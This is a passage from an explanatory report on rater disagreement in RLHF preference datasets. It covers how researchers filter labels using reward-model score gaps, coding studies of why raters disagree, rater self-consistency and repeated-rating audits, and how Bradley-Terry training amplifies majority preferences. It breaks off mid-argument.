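Most comparisons in HH-RLHF have only one label, from the person who was chatting with the model and chose between two replies. Disagreement can't be seen without a second rater, so researchers have looked for bad labels by checking whether a reward model prefers the same reply.

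Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the dataset's comparisons, in a different order for each model. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged this gap over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the data, meaning that the models, on average, scored the answer the rater had rejected higher. The researchers classified preferences as "incorrect" if the average gap was well below zero and "ambiguous" if it was close to zero, and they called both low-quality data.

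Some of the examples are convincing. One rater chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test. The average gap was -5.86, and the label would be hard to defend. In an "ambiguous" comparison with a gap of 0.0027, both answers asked for more details from a user who wanted a running routine, so it would be hard to learn much from that label.

But the method also assumes that every human choice is a noisy version of an underlying truth. Using ten models reduces the effect of chance differences in training, but the models aren't independent. They all learned from the same raters, so their combined result is roughly what the rest of the dataset would predict. A rater who likes blunt answers in a dataset full of raters who like polite ones will often get a negative gap. The same could happen to someone who reads "helpful" differently, although Anthropic had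 invited raters to interpret the word for themselves.

The researchers either flipped or softened the labels they found suspicious. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), by the same team, gives a formula for softening, which replaces the label with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the average gap. If the fourth rater's choice on the pet question had an average gap of -2, the new label would give that choice a probability of 12% and the refusal 88%. Training would then push the reward model toward the answer that the rater rejected, whereas a majority vote would only ignore the rater's choice.

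Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filter comparisons by Preference Difference. They train an initial reward model, rank the comparisons by the absolute difference between the two responses' scores, and drop those with a difference below a threshold. Because the filter ignores which response scored higher, it keeps labels that the model's scores strongly contradict.

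Lin and colleagues drop close comparisons for a statistical reason. If 95% of people would prefer an answer, a single vote for it represents them fairly well. If only 55% would, a reward model trained on that single vote still learns that the answer won, which exaggerates a near tie. Measuring a share between 30% and 70% to within ten points would take 28 to 97 ratings per comparison, depending on the share and the desired confidence, which they consider too expensive. Their objection to single votes is reasonable, but their filter, like the one suggested for Reddit's vote totals, also drops comparisons that are close because people are divided.

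*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with SelectiveRM, a method that represents the meaning of each question and answer as a list of numbers. It then tries to match the dataset's labels to the reward model's predictions, and a match counts as worse if the meanings or the ratings are far apart. The method only has to match a set fraction of the data, so it can leave out the items that match worst, which are those whose labels contradict the consensus on similar items. The paper lists "subjective bias" alongside fatigue and inattention as a cause of noise, and assumes that each answer has one true rating.

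The paper also estimates how much noise popular datasets contain, using Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels conflicting with a trained model's predictions. The estimates are 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer, 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 38.97% for HH-RLHF, and 47.77% for SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes.

The two highest figures probably combine real mistakes, differences of viewpoint and noise introduced by converting the data. The estimate can't separate these, so it doesn't give the share of careless votes. The paper counts 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice the number of comparisons, which suggests that the researchers split each pair and labeled one answer good and the other bad. A rejected answer only had to lose to its partner, so if both were good, one is now labeled "bad" and a sensible model's prediction will contradict that label. SHP would have the same problem, since its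 losing comments may also be well liked.

### Does the filtering help?

Pipeline builders have good reason to filter out careless ratings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because a response was incomplete, a participant failed an attention check, or the behavior otherwise looked abnormal. Attention checks are useful because they test whether participants are reading without requiring them to share the majority's preferences.

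Filtering by agreement often improves measured accuracy too. In *Secrets of RLHF*, reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest gaps scored worse than chance on the validation set. Models trained on the next fifth scored about 50%, and the rest of the data helped. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that models trained on HelpSteer2 score above 80% on a difficult part of RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, while similar models trained on HH-RLHF and two other datasets don't exceed 60%. These datasets also differ in their questions, answers and raters, so filtering can't explain the whole difference.

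How much such gains mean depends on the test, because a reward model that ignores minority raters will lose points only if the test includes comparisons where a minority disagrees.

| Source | How it measures success | What happens to divided opinion |
|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | RewardBench, plus 352 of its own comparisons | RewardBench has one correct answer per pair; the 352 comparisons passed the agreement filters |
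| *Secrets of RLHF* | Analysis on HH-RLHF comparisons | GPT-4, an OpenAI model, cleaned the labels |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4's verdicts, and an accuracy estimate based on the reward model's own score gaps | One AI judge stands in for all raters |
| *Omni-Reward* | Its own benchmark | The builders removed pairs without a consensus |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Comparisons with a strong preference | The researchers excluded slight preferences |

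None of these tests would reveal the loss of a minority's views. Some also share assumptions with the filter. *Secrets of RLHF* supports its method by showing that GPT-4 agrees with 95.6% of the labels that have the largest gaps and only 16.4% of those with the lowest. That is good evidence that two kinds of AI judge agree, and the label about studying suggests that they are often right. But it can't show that a dissenting rater was careless, because GPT-4's judgments may simply match the more common view. *HelpSteer3-Preference* makes a related criticism of RewardBench, where GPT-4 determined some of the correct answers, which gave an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

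Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 comparisons 12 times each, and found that its judgments were more consistent when the gap between the reward model's scores was large. But asking one judge the same question repeatedly measures that judge's uncertainty, not disagreement between people.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a test without filtering out disagreement among raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The models predicted those choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. The small drop suggests that the models had learned preferences that most of these raters shared, though the test would not detect a minority with different preferences if it were spread evenly across the five groups.

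These scores are not comparable to the higher 94.1% that *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports on RewardBench, because a model can score that high only on a test with little or no rater disagreement. If two raters agree 72.6% of the time, as OpenAI's did, even a perfect model of the group can match a randomly chosen rater on at most about 84% of comparisons.

So filtering makes reward models better at picking the answer that most people, or GPT-4, would pick. Developers usually want that for questions with a correct answer. These tests don't show whether filtering makes the models better or worse on contested comparisons.

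### What laboratories disclose about their raters

Most of these rules come from academic papers and open datasets, because the leading laboratories now publish very little about theirs. Chalkidis reviewed the documentation for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, covering models released up to August 2025. The review used ten questions, including how each company hired, selected and trained raters and whether it filtered their preferences. Only GPT, Claude and Llama had detailed documentation for early projects, and documentation for later models was much sparser or absent.

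Chalkidis found nothing new about hiring raters or filtering preference data for GPT-4 and its successors. The Gemma and Qwen documents cover neither topic. Meta described a multi-step test for Llama 2 that partly measured candidates' alignment with its quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics, but it isn't clear whether the people who compared answers had to take it. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, but don't explain how those platforms choose or dismiss them.

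Secrecy is one possible reason. Chalkidis also suggests that companies may have nothing new to report, that they have turned to reasoning and other capabilities, and that AI models now supply much of the feedback.

Academic researchers have become more open about some details of annotation. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a large survey of language technology research, found that the share of annotation work reporting the total number of raters rose from 49.5% in 2018–2021 to 68.4% in 2022–2025. But the share reporting how many raters judged each item fell from 68.9% to 63.2%, and without that number a reader can't tell whether a label came from a split vote or from a single rater.

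## Why raters disagree: coded comparisons, surveys and repeated ratings

A developer who overrules a dissenting rater is guessing why the rater disagreed. Researchers have looked for the reasons by studying the comparisons that divide raters, the raters' backgrounds and, less often, how raters respond when asked the same question twice. Their findings don't fit together neatly.

### Disagreement before preference data

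Language researchers debated rater disagreement for years before they had preference data. Much of the debate concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which seems as if it should have right answers. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gathered about 19,840 judgments of such sentence pairs from 50 raters, who answered on a graded scale. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) cites their work as showing that the disagreements are reproducible. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.

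A reproducible split didn't come from a few careless raters in one group. It could still come from guessing, since a sentence pair that leaves everyone unsure would divide any new group of raters too. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) provides some evidence against guessing. Its raters could choose more than one label per pair, but they chose only one in 83% of responses. The paper concludes that much of the variation is between people who have each made up their minds. This doesn't show whether the same people would choose the same labels a month later.

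Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for cases where several labels are plausible, because "disagreement" implies that the conflicting views can't all hold. Aroyo and Welty had already argued in 2015 that a text can have a range of reasonable interpretations. Plank also observed that researchers had largely overlooked the practical problem of telling errors from variation.

Some disagreements do have a correct answer. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a task built on sentences like "she began the book", where the reader must supply a missing verb such as "reading". Raters disagreed about what followed from the sentences, although typically only one label was correct.

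How to interpret disagreement therefore depends on the task. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) sort tasks by how subjective they are. Counting how often "Susan" appears in a document has one correct answer, so disagreement is noise. Image classification includes some truly ambiguous cases even with good guidelines. Identifying sexist language depends on raters' own experience and beliefs, so disagreement is worth keeping, although some of it will still come from carelessness. They also retell a cautionary tale about researchers who worked hard to get high agreement when classifying violence on television, and achieved it, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

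Preference data mixes these types. One comparison may depend on an arithmetic error and the next on whether a poem is good.

### What divides raters of chat answers

The most detailed study of such comparisons is by Zhang and colleagues, who had the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They found that 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were contested. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of the MultiPref comparisons and 15% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

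The two datasets aren't directly comparable. MultiPref's raters chose between the answers, while HelpSteer2's scored each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred a slight preference from a difference of one point and a strong one from a difference of two or more.

To find out why the raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 contested comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then coded 50 new comparisons from each dataset. A comparison could have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160%.

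| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What raters differ over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | How much detail or explanation to give |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Which reading of the request to answer |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Creative writing, such as a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
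| Complexity | 10% | 10% | How much knowledge to assume when explaining Schrödinger's cat |
| Refusing in different ways | 20% | 0% | How to decline or correct a loaded question |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether the request is safe to answer, as with the pet question |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Whether to help design a video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether the model should attempt a garbled sum or say that it can't |
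| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Mistakes that some raters miss or mind less |

Length is by far the most common cause of disagreement, and most disagreement has little to do with politics. Raters as a group tend to favor longer answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often differ over how long an answer needs to be. Political and moral questions cause disagreement mainly through refusals and safety, which account for a substantial part of it in MultiPref and hardly any in HelpSteer2. A typical dissenting rater is therefore more likely to be someone who wanted the 53-word answer about necklaces than someone voting along party lines, as on Twitter and Reddit.

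The dissent still matters. If a third of users prefer short answers and a majority vote removes their preference from each label, the chat model will be too wordy for them on every topic.

### Can coders tell why a rater disagreed?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than rater error. Their table supports a weaker claim, because its "errors" category covers mistakes in the models' answers, and no category covers raters who clicked the wrong button or skimmed the text. Xu, Santosh and Plank write that fewer than 25% of the disagreements should count as pure annotation error, but the coding didn't measure annotation error.

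Coding the comparisons could hardly have identified raters' slips, because a slip leaves no trace in the two answers. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a coder can usually find a sensible reason for disagreement, even if the dissenting rater wasn't paying attention. Researchers could check for this by mixing in comparisons on which raters agreed, without telling the coders which were which. If verbosity also turned up in 38% of those, it would not explain why raters disagreed on the others.

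The three coders agreed reasonably well. Their Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets of causes, was 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2. But they could have agreed on a cause that the raters wouldn't recognize. The percentages are also rough because they come from 50 comparisons per dataset, so an observed 24% is compatible with a true share of about 14% to 37%.

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked raters to explain their labels for sentence pairs, then compared the causes of disagreement in those explanations with the causes linguists had assigned earlier. The two sets matched poorly (alpha 0.30). In about 13% of cases, raters gave the same label but understood the text differently, so a unanimous vote can hide a disagreement. Something similar probably applies to chat answers, although experts may find it easier to guess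 why someone preferred a shorter reply than why someone read a sentence in an unexpected way.

The coding shows that raters could reasonably disagree about something in nearly every contested comparison, but not how often that was why they disagreed.

### What a rater's background explains

If dissent reflects a stable viewpoint, it might correlate with rater characteristics such as age or politics. Several datasets make it possible to check. PRISM contains ratings of chat answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and DICES contains judgments of the safety of AI systems from a deliberately varied group of raters. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Sap and others (2022) in which judgments of offensive language varied with raters' backgrounds and identities. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that raters' answers to questions about hate speech differed systematically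 by age and personality.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how large such effects are. They had 100 people each rate the same 150 requests to a chat model on a scale from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). They chose requests across the whole range, including many borderline cases, such as a question about which objects the academic literature on self-harm mentions most. The participants also answered questions about their demographics, values, empathy and experience online.

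Ten of the 13 traits and summary factors predicted the ratings. People who had seen more toxic behavior online or used social media more tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Together, though, the traits explained only 2.3% of the variance. Allowing them to interact, so that politics could matter more for people with certain experiences, raised this to 6.9%.

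Li and colleagues point out that these figures are low partly by design, because most of the variance comes from the requests, which range from harmless to dangerous. In a separate model, features of the requests explained 27.3% of the variance. Even with that part removed, the traits explain only about 3% of the remaining variance, or 9% with interactions. The true shares are somewhat higher, since the listed features can't capture everything about a request, but demographic and psychological questionnaires evidently miss most of how raters differ.

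The rest isn't just noise. A rater's taste for short answers might be stable and have nothing to do with age, income or religion. Li and colleagues also found that safety models predicted people's ratings better after the researchers adapted them to the individual, and this adaptation wouldn't help much if individuals were merely erratic.

This means a developer can recruit a demographically balanced group of raters and still get unbalanced preferences. It also means that demographics are a crude way to find raters who share preferences, and that grouping raters by their ratings is safer.

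### When several answers are acceptable

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that even "Malaysian users" shouldn't be treated as having one preference. Some people would date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A pipeline that selects a single winner has to drop one of these answers.

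The researchers drew topics from Malaysian online discussions and had three AI models write an answer to each prompt. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three of them judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. They marked each answer acceptable or not and briefly explained why, but didn't have to pick a winner. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers had majority approval. For one prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against obligations to an employer.

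The 79% is about what one would expect from generous raters, whatever their reasons, so it isn't evidence that particular answers appealed to particular groups. Participants approved 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If every approval were an independent draw with that probability, an answer would win at least two of three votes 72% of the time (0.649³ + 3 × 0.649² × 0.351), and at least two of the three answers to a prompt would do so 80% of the time. By the same calculation, at least two answers would win all three votes on 18% of prompts, and Chua and colleagues found 21.5%.

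Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate approval. Participants who accepted more answers were no less likely to accept those that the majority supported (r = -0.09). But with 20 people the check could easily miss a real relationship, and when most answers have majority support, a generous rater will usually agree with the majority. The written explanations are better evidence that approval was not indiscriminate, because they give coherent reasons for accepting answers that would have lost.

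The study also covers a narrow range of material. Chua and colleagues sought out value-laden topics, and only 107 of the initial 371 prompts remained. They assigned raters at random, so a question about Sabah might have gone to three people from Kuala Lumpur. They suspect that random assignment hid some disagreement, and describe the study as a diagnostic rather than an estimate for Malaysia.

The study confirms that people can vote against an answer they find acceptable. In 225 of 321 cases, a participant accepted more than one answer to the same prompt. A forced choice would have recorded one winner each time, and labeling the losing answers "low quality" would often have contradicted the raters' own judgments.

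### When raters disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that all this research on how to represent diverse preferences skips an earlier question, whether the ratings express preferences at all. They looked in PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of identical or similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

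Some of the inconsistent ratings are hard to defend. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the same correct answer about burying a geocache at 89 one time and 15 the other. The greeting scores might simply be random, so we don't need a theory of human values to explain them.

But the overall percentages mix such cases with others that aren't inconsistent in the ordinary sense. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the rest, people gave different scores to different answers, as they should if one answer was better. An appendix to the paper also reports a rate of 55% at the same similarity cutoff, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9%. The 55% comes from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs.

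The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. No participant rated the same request twice, so the researchers chose seven pairs of similar requests, which gave 673 pairs of ratings across the 100 participants. They considered three of the request pairs equivalent, but in the other four, which supplied 392 of the 673 rating pairs, they expected one request to be rated more harmful. For example, asking which personal details a school records about its students is more intrusive than asking how it records their grades. Participants rated the first request 23 points more harmful on average, as the researchers expected, but a gap of that size counts toward the 35.7%.

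The equivalent pairs are more informative. Participants' ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. Even here, some differences may be reasonable. Two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems got average ratings of 80 and 65. Random answers would have canceled out in the averages, so the gap suggests that many raters saw something worse in the first wording, which mentions ignoring alarms. For two innocuous questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 89% of participants gave ratings within 15 points of each other.

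Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 of the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. They classified 25 (57%) as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference and gave a score because the task required one. Another 14 (32%) were "constructed preferences", where the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

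The 57% applies only to the 44 inconsistent cases, which the researchers selected for a gap of at least 15 points. The 25 non-attitudes are less than 4% of the 683 pairs, although nobody coded the other pairs.

The classification also depends heavily on the subject. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, and decided that nobody could about a greeting. They classified all 18 cases with generic content and seven of the eight factual ones as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or creative content. By their account, pure non-attitudes are therefore most common where a dispute matters least. One participant rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers treated this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

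### Does filtering inconsistent raters remove noise or leniency?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict for 18.6% of requests. Such a large effect would be surprising if the filter had removed only random answers. It occurred because consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than inconsistent ones. Across raters, inconsistency and average harm rating correlated at -0.65.

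The effect looks smaller in the appendix than in the headline figure. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating exceeded 50. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests, and keeping only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The headline figure apparently adds these together, since the total of 28 is 18.7% of the requests. Filtering out only the inconsistent raters would then change 11.3% of the verdicts. Many of the requests were also deliberately borderline, so a small shift in ratings could change their verdicts.

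A more basic question is what "inconsistent" means here, because this analysis compares each rater's ratings of different requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than repeated or near-identical items. The researchers divided the variance of each rater's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of that rater's ratings. A low ratio means that the rater treats requests on the same theme alike. But requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who carefully distinguishes a mild privacy request from a serious one will have a higher ratio than one who rates both 90.

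Strict raters might also have low ratios just because the scale stops at 100. Dividing by each rater's own variance corrects for some of this, but not necessarily all. Suppose a lenient rater scores the five requests in each of three serious themes at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the five in a mild theme at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A strict rater ranks them in the same order but gives every request 40 points more, up to the maximum of 100. The serious themes each get one 90 and four 100s. The lenient rater's average ratio is 0.48 and the strict rater's is 0.35, so the strict rater looks more consistent, although both apply the same standard and neither makes mistakes.

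The effect depends on the mix of themes. With one serious theme and one mild one, the same two raters get ratios of 0.38 and 0.40, and the difference slightly reverses. A ceiling effect could therefore account for part of the correlation, but finding out how much would require going back to the ratings. A simple test would be to recompute the correlation using only requests that nearly everyone scores in the middle of the scale.

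Until someone does this, using the ratio to screen raters would be risky. A developer who dropped raters with high ratios would be removing lenient people, which would raise the average harm rating, and might record this as an improvement in data quality. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether such filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographics, politics and psychological traits did little to predict who would have a high ratio.

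### What it would take to settle the question

Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to real differences between people, while Ghafouri and colleagues think many ratings don't reflect a real preference. Either could explain disagreements over verbosity, which is involved in at least a third of contested comparisons. The rater who chose the short answer about necklaces may always prefer short answers, or may have been in a hurry. Zhang and colleagues had several raters per comparison but only one judgment from each, so they couldn't tell which. Ghafouri and colleagues had several judgments from the same person, but these were scores for single items, and few of the items were exact repeats.

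The best direct evidence on preferences is the ten-person retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, but even for strong preferences they chose the same side in only 34 of 46 cases (74%).

That is enough inconsistency to cause a lot of apparent disagreement. If raters share a preference but each departs from it by chance 15% of the time, they will agree with themselves about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Four such raters would not be unanimous on nearly half of all comparisons, more than the 39% that were contested in MultiPref. The calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because some participants may have switched to "about the same" the second time rather than to the other answer. The pairs also differed mainly in how they used personal information about the participant, which may be harder to judge than length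 or accuracy. Still, a high rate of contested comparisons isn't by itself evidence of diverse viewpoints.

To separate the two, one needs to compare how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with others. Suppose rater i prefers answer A with probability p_i each time, and that judgments are otherwise independent. Averaged over raters,

(agreement with oneself) − (agreement with another rater) = 2 × Var(p_i)

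If everyone has the same probability, the variance is zero and raters agree with themselves no more often than with each other. On the pet question, where three quarters of votes went to the refusal, two different raters will agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) whatever the reason for the split. Raters will also agree with themselves 62.5% of the time if the split is random variation around a shared judgment, but 100% of the time if it comes from two groups with fixed views.

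*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports both how closely raters agreed with each other and how consistent each was on repeated items, although its eight raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better. They used a five-point scale, and each rated three pairs a second time with the answers in reverse order. All 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity were within one point of the original, and 16 were identical. Two different raters were within one point of each other only 78% of the time. Ratings of similarity in meaning and in form followed the same pattern. Raters seem to have had their own stable ideas of what "similar" means. But the repeats came in the same session, though at least 12 items later, so some raters may have remembered their first answers.

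### Repeated ratings as an audit

Repeated ratings can also help a developer decide whether a dissenting rater is careless. In the worked example from the previous section, a careful rater from the minority camp and a majority-camp rater who guessed on 60% of comparisons both matched the majority label 68% of the time. If both rated the same comparisons twice, the careful rater, who errs on 5% of comparisons, would repeat their answer about 90% of the time, while the guesser would do so about 66% of the time.

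*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking whether each rater gives the same answer when asked twice on subjective tasks. People can have different favorite ice cream flavors, but each person should name the same one both times. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project on how robots should behave around people, uses such a check. Each participant judges the same 20 out of 1,800 scenarios again, and the researchers give more weight to participants whose answers are stable, so someone with unusual but steady views keeps their full weight.

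Repeating ratings adds a moderate cost. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, a project with a $5,000 budget would spend another $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank the other raters. A rater who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency from about 58% to 92%.

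Whether a score is good also depends on the task. Raters in *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) were 90.5% consistent when they compared annotations of a text using three written rules. It would be unfair to expect the same consistency from people choosing between two poems, so a developer should compare raters with others who judged similar material.

Checking a rater's existing judgments for contradictions takes less work than collecting repeat ratings. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking sets of three items, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C shouldn't prefer C to A. This only works where the rater has compared all three items with each other, and many preference datasets show only two answers per prompt. A rater can also have a good reason for contradictory preferences, such as judging two of the pairs on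 grammar and the third on fluency.

Repeated ratings also miss some problems. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either will look very reliable. Reversing the order of the answers exposes a rater who always clicks on the left, but it won't expose this one. As noted earlier, repeated ratings also won't reveal that a rater reads the instructions differently from everyone else. In both cases, one has to ask raters for their reasons.

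An inconsistent rating isn't always the rater's fault. If most raters change their minds about a comparison, the two responses may be about equally good, or the question may be too vague to judge. It then makes sense to keep the raters and either record a tie or rewrite the question.

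## What a single score learns from divided raters: the mathematics

Most preference datasets contain no repeated ratings, and many don't record who cast which vote, but developers still train reward models on them. Much of what a reward model learns from divided votes follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, and short calculations can show most of it.

### Why error and viewpoint look the same

Suppose 70% of votes on the pet question favor the refusal and 30% favor the list of methods. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this split when the refusal's score is higher than the list's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

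Very different groups of raters could produce that split. Everyone might prefer the refusal but pick the list by mistake 30% of the time. Or 30% of raters might always prefer the list, while the rest always prefer the refusal. Or 40% might prefer the refusal while the other 60% guess, either because they have no preference and the form doesn't offer a tie, or because they aren't reading. Half of the guessers would pick the refusal, adding 30% to the 40% who prefer it.

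*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that even unlimited anonymous votes reveal only the overall balance between two answers. If two groups of raters have the same balance but disagree for different reasons, no test based on those votes can reliably tell them apart. So a developer can't know from the votes whether to remove the disagreement as noise, adapt the chat model to different users, or ask raters for more information.

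The groups do look different once the developer knows which votes came from the same rater. Take two comparisons that each split 70/30, and suppose that the same people belong to the camp, or guess, on both:

| Raters | Dissent on both comparisons | Change their answer when asked the same question again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone errs 30% of the time | 9% | 42% |
| A fixed camp of 30% disagrees | 30% | 0% |
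| 60% guess, 40% prefer the refusal | 15% | 30% |

If 30% of raters dissent each time through independent error, only about 9% (0.3 × 0.3) would be expected to dissent both times, whereas every member of a fixed camp would. Among 50 raters, one would expect four or five double dissenters from error and 15 from a camp, so a small pilot study would usually show the difference.

A result near 9% doesn't rule out viewpoints, however. If one comparison divides raters over length and the other over religion, different people may be in the minority each time. A result above 9% doesn't prove there is a camp either, since a group of careless raters could also produce it, as in the last row.

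Asking the same rater the same question twice is more conclusive, for the reason given in the previous section. Two different raters disagree 42% of the time in every row of the table. Lasting differences between raters account for none of that disagreement in the pure error case, all of it in the camp case, and 12 of the 42 percentage points in the guesser case. The guesser case has some lasting differences because raters who care differ from raters who don't, even though nobody prefers the list. Letting raters answer "no preference" would expose this case directly if the guessers are indifferent rather than careless.

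*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in principle, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of views, while only one is not. A single comparison can be enough if it also records whether the preference is strong. Developers therefore waste useful information when they reduce graded ratings to wins and losses, as they commonly do. The proofs assume that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of an answer's features, that all raters' weights have the same overall size, and that developers can construct a comparison to test any combination of features. Real datasets fall well short of the last condition.

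### How training widens the gap

A chat model trained on a 70/30 split won't necessarily give the refusal 70% of the time. Training usually maximizes the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Call the weight of that penalty β. If training finds the best possible balance between the two, the result follows a formula that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give in slightly different notation:

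odds after training = odds before training × exp(score gap / β)

Suppose the starting model gives the refusal and the list equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives them in the ratio 7 to 3, the same as the raters' votes. With β = 0.5, the ratio is about 5.4 to 1. With β = 0.1, it is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784 to 1, so users would almost never see the list even though it got 30% of the votes.

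Taking a majority vote first makes the ratio even more extreme. If each label comes from three randomly chosen raters, the refusal wins 78.4% of the labels. The score gap grows to 1.29, and with β = 0.1 the ratio becomes about 397,000 to 1.

These figures assume that the reward model has learned the exact gap, that nobody rescales its scores, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, training may stop earlier, and a reward model's score for one question also depends on what it learned from other questions. The starting odds matter too, since a model that initially gave the list 1,000 times as often as the refusal would end up giving the refusal only about five times as often as the list. The ratios show how a modest majority can turn into near-uniform behavior, but they aren't exact predictions. Halpern and colleagues cite research on this effect under the name "preference collapse".

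Amplification is useful when dissent comes from rater error, because raters who are right 70% of the time produce a chat model that is right almost every time. But it also almost eliminates the answer preferred by a minority of raters when they disagree because they want something different.

### Pooled votes follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled votes ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of votes each answer wins against the others. With more than two answers, the ranking of any pair therefore depends on how each does against the other answers, as well as on the size of the majority between them.

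The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score independently of the others. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, the number of wins the formula predicts for each answer equals the number the answer actually got. An answer with more wins therefore needs a higher score.

The Borda count does not account for how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Its makers ask students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

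Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of students have high incomes and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points to the average student (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But it wins only 20% of the votes, because each student casts one vote however much they gain or lose, so its score is ln 4, or 1.39, lower than the score for leaving the grant out. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained chatbot would mention the grant about once in a million replies.

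Pooled training doesn't always follow the majority either, as another of their examples shows:

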